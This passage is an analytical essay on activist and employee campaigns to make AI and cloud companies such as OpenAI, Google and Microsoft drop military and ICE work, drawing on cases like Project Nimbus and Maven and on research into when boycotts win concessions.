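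Some DeepMind staff in Britain have turned to unions instead. On 12 November two unions asked a government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to allow a ballot on union recognition for about 1,000 employees in product-focused roles (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). A union would make these employees harder to ignore, but compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not give them a veto over military contracts.

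### Project Nimbus and Microsoft's decision in 2025

Google and Amazon have made no comparable concession over Project Nimbus, their cloud and AI contract with the Israeli government, reportedly worth $1.2 billion. The campaign No Tech for Apartheid organises staff at both companies and wants them to drop the contract. Google fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins at its offices. Biddle reported in October 2026 that Nimbus was still supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. When EFF asked how the two companies were keeping their human rights promises, neither gave a substantive answer.

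Microsoft did more in 2025, after evidence emerged that an Israeli military unit was breaking the company's rules. Staff had been protesting for almost a year by then. Hossam Nasr, who helped start the group No Azure for Apartheid, lost his job the day after he organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus in October 2024. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, reversing its position of a few months earlier, according to AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*.

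In his statement, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith based the decision on the company's standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Because of its privacy commitments to customers, Microsoft did not look at the unit's data, but its own business records supported parts of The Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information Microsoft could not access.

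Microsoft's concession was narrow. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups had asked it to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit apparently moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the report, weeks before Microsoft acted. The unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian text carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

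The two campaigns probably had different results because Microsoft faced published evidence of a specific use that its terms prohibited. Employees risked their jobs in both campaigns, so their commitment does not explain the difference.

### Contracts with ICE and the border agency

The 2018 campaigns against immigration contracts achieved less than the campaign against Maven at about the same time. More than 100 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its work for ICE, and more than 650 Salesforce employees asked their company to re-examine its work for Customs and Border Protection. Both companies kept the contracts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that ICE was using the company's cloud for email, calendars and documents, not for separating families at the border. Amazon's government cloud still hosts many of the databases that Homeland Security uses to track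 and deport immigrants, according to *ICE Boycott List 2026* (2026), from the campaign site Boycott Citizens.

Some smaller suppliers gave way in 2026. Berlin (2026), in *It’s ICE or us*, an activist's account, describes four of them:

- Opus, a property developer, abandoned a plan to lease ICE a warehouse in Minnesota within a morning, after residents flooded it with calls.
- Holman, a car company in New Jersey, turned down a $10 million contract to fit out ICE vans.
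- DLR Group, an architecture firm, promised to stop working on ICE detention and to donate the $300,000 it had earned, after dozens of employees spoke out.
- Citizens Bank said it would end its credit agreements with two private prison companies after a seven-month campaign, during which Jersey City alone moved to withdraw $265 million.

Berlin was looking for successes, so we can't tell from these cases how often such campaigns fail. But they show the value of a precise demand. Each campaign asked for one decision that the company could make alone, and anyone could check the result. By contrast, the January letter from Minnesota's chief executives did not commit any of them to drop a contract.

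### What research says about concessions

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. The sample covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies, all reported in at least one of five national newspapers, and about a quarter won a concession (Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011)).

The DevDay coalition's chance of winning a concession is probably lower than a quarter. The sample leaves out boycotts that the national press ignored, and some of the concessions it counts were easy to make. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that campaigners considered racist and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. The most common grievances in the sample were about religion and race. Asking a company to give up a government customer is a bigger demand than most of those the boycotts made.

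The boycotts seem to have worked mainly through publicity, with little effect on sales. King found that a target's share price fell by half a per cent on average after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. In an earlier paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King studied why some companies gave in. According to a summary of that study, companies were more likely to give in when the boycott attracted a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation and sales were already suffering. These are correlations, and reporters may pay more attention to boycotts that already look likely to succeed.

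Public demonstrations brought a boycott more coverage but had no direct effect on the target company's share price. The DevDay rally got little coverage, so it probably put little pressure on OpenAI through publicity. Bad publicity could harm OpenAI more once its shares trade on an exchange.

*Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) found that protests hurt share prices more when they presented something unexpected about the company. King told Kellogg Insight's *The Insightful Leader* (2021) that, after a protest, share prices fell by an average of 1 per cent over 26 days. King also warned that companies had been more willing to announce changes to consumer safety policies than to carry them out.

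Later studies looked for effects beyond the share price. *Blacklisted Businesses* found that after a boycott, politicians returned more of the targeted company's donations and it won fewer government contracts. The DevDay coalition is unlikely to get the Pentagon and ICE to drop OpenAI this way. The loss of contracts relies on officials wanting to avoid a controversial supplier, and those two agencies are the main reason OpenAI is controversial. Another study, reported in strategy+business's *Boycotts unsettle boards*, linked boycotts to turnover among company directors.

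Berlin cites King's work to suggest that little-known companies may be the easiest to influence, because they have less practice at handling criticism. The four cases are consistent with that, but King's data support the opposite view. Highly admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King thought they had the most to gain from conceding early. OpenAI's fame should therefore help a campaign get attention, although the company is well prepared for criticism.

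### OpenAI's military work

Employees are probably the protesters' best source of pressure, because they are hard to replace and have already made Brockman back down. But the letter that OpenAI and Google employees signed in March asked for limits on military use, a smaller demand than leaving. Their influence may also shrink as AI does more of the research. Laura Nolan said technology companies already hope AI can replace engineers.

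The Pentagon had committed little money to OpenAI by the spring. Google's Maven contract was also small, but Google hoped to earn much more, and OpenAI presumably also cares most about future contracts. Before withdrawing, OpenAI would also have to weigh the risk of retaliation, given what happened to Anthropic. Google faced no comparable punishment for leaving Maven.

No public document shows the Pentagon crossing OpenAI's red lines. If a leak showed analysts using OpenAI's models to track Americans through purchased location data, the company would be in a similar position to Microsoft in 2025. Such a leak is less likely on a classified network. OpenAI's monitoring might let it see more than Microsoft could, but the public would not necessarily hear about it. Even if a breach became public, Microsoft's example suggests that OpenAI would block that use and keep the customer.

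The Pentagon has many suppliers besides OpenAI, including Google, which EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists among the companies in the May agreements. But a company may concede even when rivals want the work. Google gave up the Maven work although other technology giants had also wanted it, according to The Intercept (2019). The number of rivals matters more to what a withdrawal would achieve than to whether a company concedes.

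Together, these conditions make tighter limits on a contract more likely than an exit from it. The backlash in March, which included the QuitGPT boycott, led OpenAI to tighten its surveillance terms.

### The use of OpenAI's models by ICE

The ICE demand would be cheaper to meet. No direct contract between OpenAI and ICE is on record, and ICE has retired the one tool known to use an OpenAI model, so a promise not to sell to ICE would cost OpenAI little revenue. It might, however, complicate OpenAI's government-wide sales deal.

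Staff pressure is harder to organise at OpenAI. Employees at DLR Group could speak out because they learned what their firm was designing. A list of government uses, including those through resellers and contractors, would give OpenAI's staff the same chance and would be a modest demand for the coalition to make.

OpenAI also has no known rule against immigration enforcement, so ICE's use of its models would not clearly violate one. If campaigners first persuaded OpenAI to prohibit the use of its models for finding people to deport, later evidence about a tool such as Palantir's ELITE would put the company under much more pressure. Google's reversal shows that a company can withdraw such a rule, but it would have to do so publicly or risk someone noticing.

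Cities and universities that pay for ChatGPT could also put pressure on OpenAI by making renewal depend on a promise about ICE, much as Jersey City used its deposits as leverage in the Citizens Bank campaign. A city council can debate a contract in public, which attracts local coverage.

ICE would probably have little trouble finding another language model. OpenAI could still concede, but the concession would have less effect on ICE.

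### Does a withdrawal only move the contract?

Maven best supports the view that withdrawals are pointless. Google's staff kept their company out of the project for years but did not stop it. Palantir replaced Google soon after it left, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the military used the resulting system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

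OpenAI's withdrawal could leave the Pentagon with fewer limits if a company with looser terms, such as Google, took over its work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that Google's contract lacks the surveillance guarantee that OpenAI's seemed to contain, and that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful government use. If Google replaced OpenAI, the coalition's demand could therefore conflict with QuitGPT's narrower aim of preventing surveillance and autonomous weapons.

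Berlin replies that every withdrawal causes a delay, because the agency has to find a replacement and sign a new contract. Berlin does not measure these delays, but ICE's purchasing suggests they can be long. Its contract with the technology company CACI to monitor up to a million people ended in March 2025, and in late September 2026 the replacement from Thomson Reuters was only about to start. More than 50 companies had responded to ICE's first inquiry, but ICE received just one offer after it changed the requirements, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*. There is no sign that a supplier's refusal caused the gap, but ICE might have had to start again if Thomson Reuters had pulled out.

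The argument that a refusal causes delay is weaker for language models, which are easier to replace than a surveillance service built on a company's own data. Palantir says its software works with many models. Classified networks are a partial exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that adding models to them took "a lot of work" and that the department had depended on a single AI supplier but would never do so again. A refusal by OpenAI in February 2026, just as the Pentagon was cutting off Anthropic, would therefore have caused much more disruption than one in September, when the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies.

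Several companies refusing together would also have more effect than one. When Google left Maven, the Pentagon could turn to Palantir. If most of the leading AI developers rejected the same use, the military would have to accept a weaker model, build its own or change its terms. In 2026 the other leading companies moved toward accepting the military's terms, and only Anthropic held out.

Some people would refuse the work even if it made no difference to the outcome. Liguori told The Intercept that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people. Her objection is to her own part in the work, so it applies even if someone else would do it.
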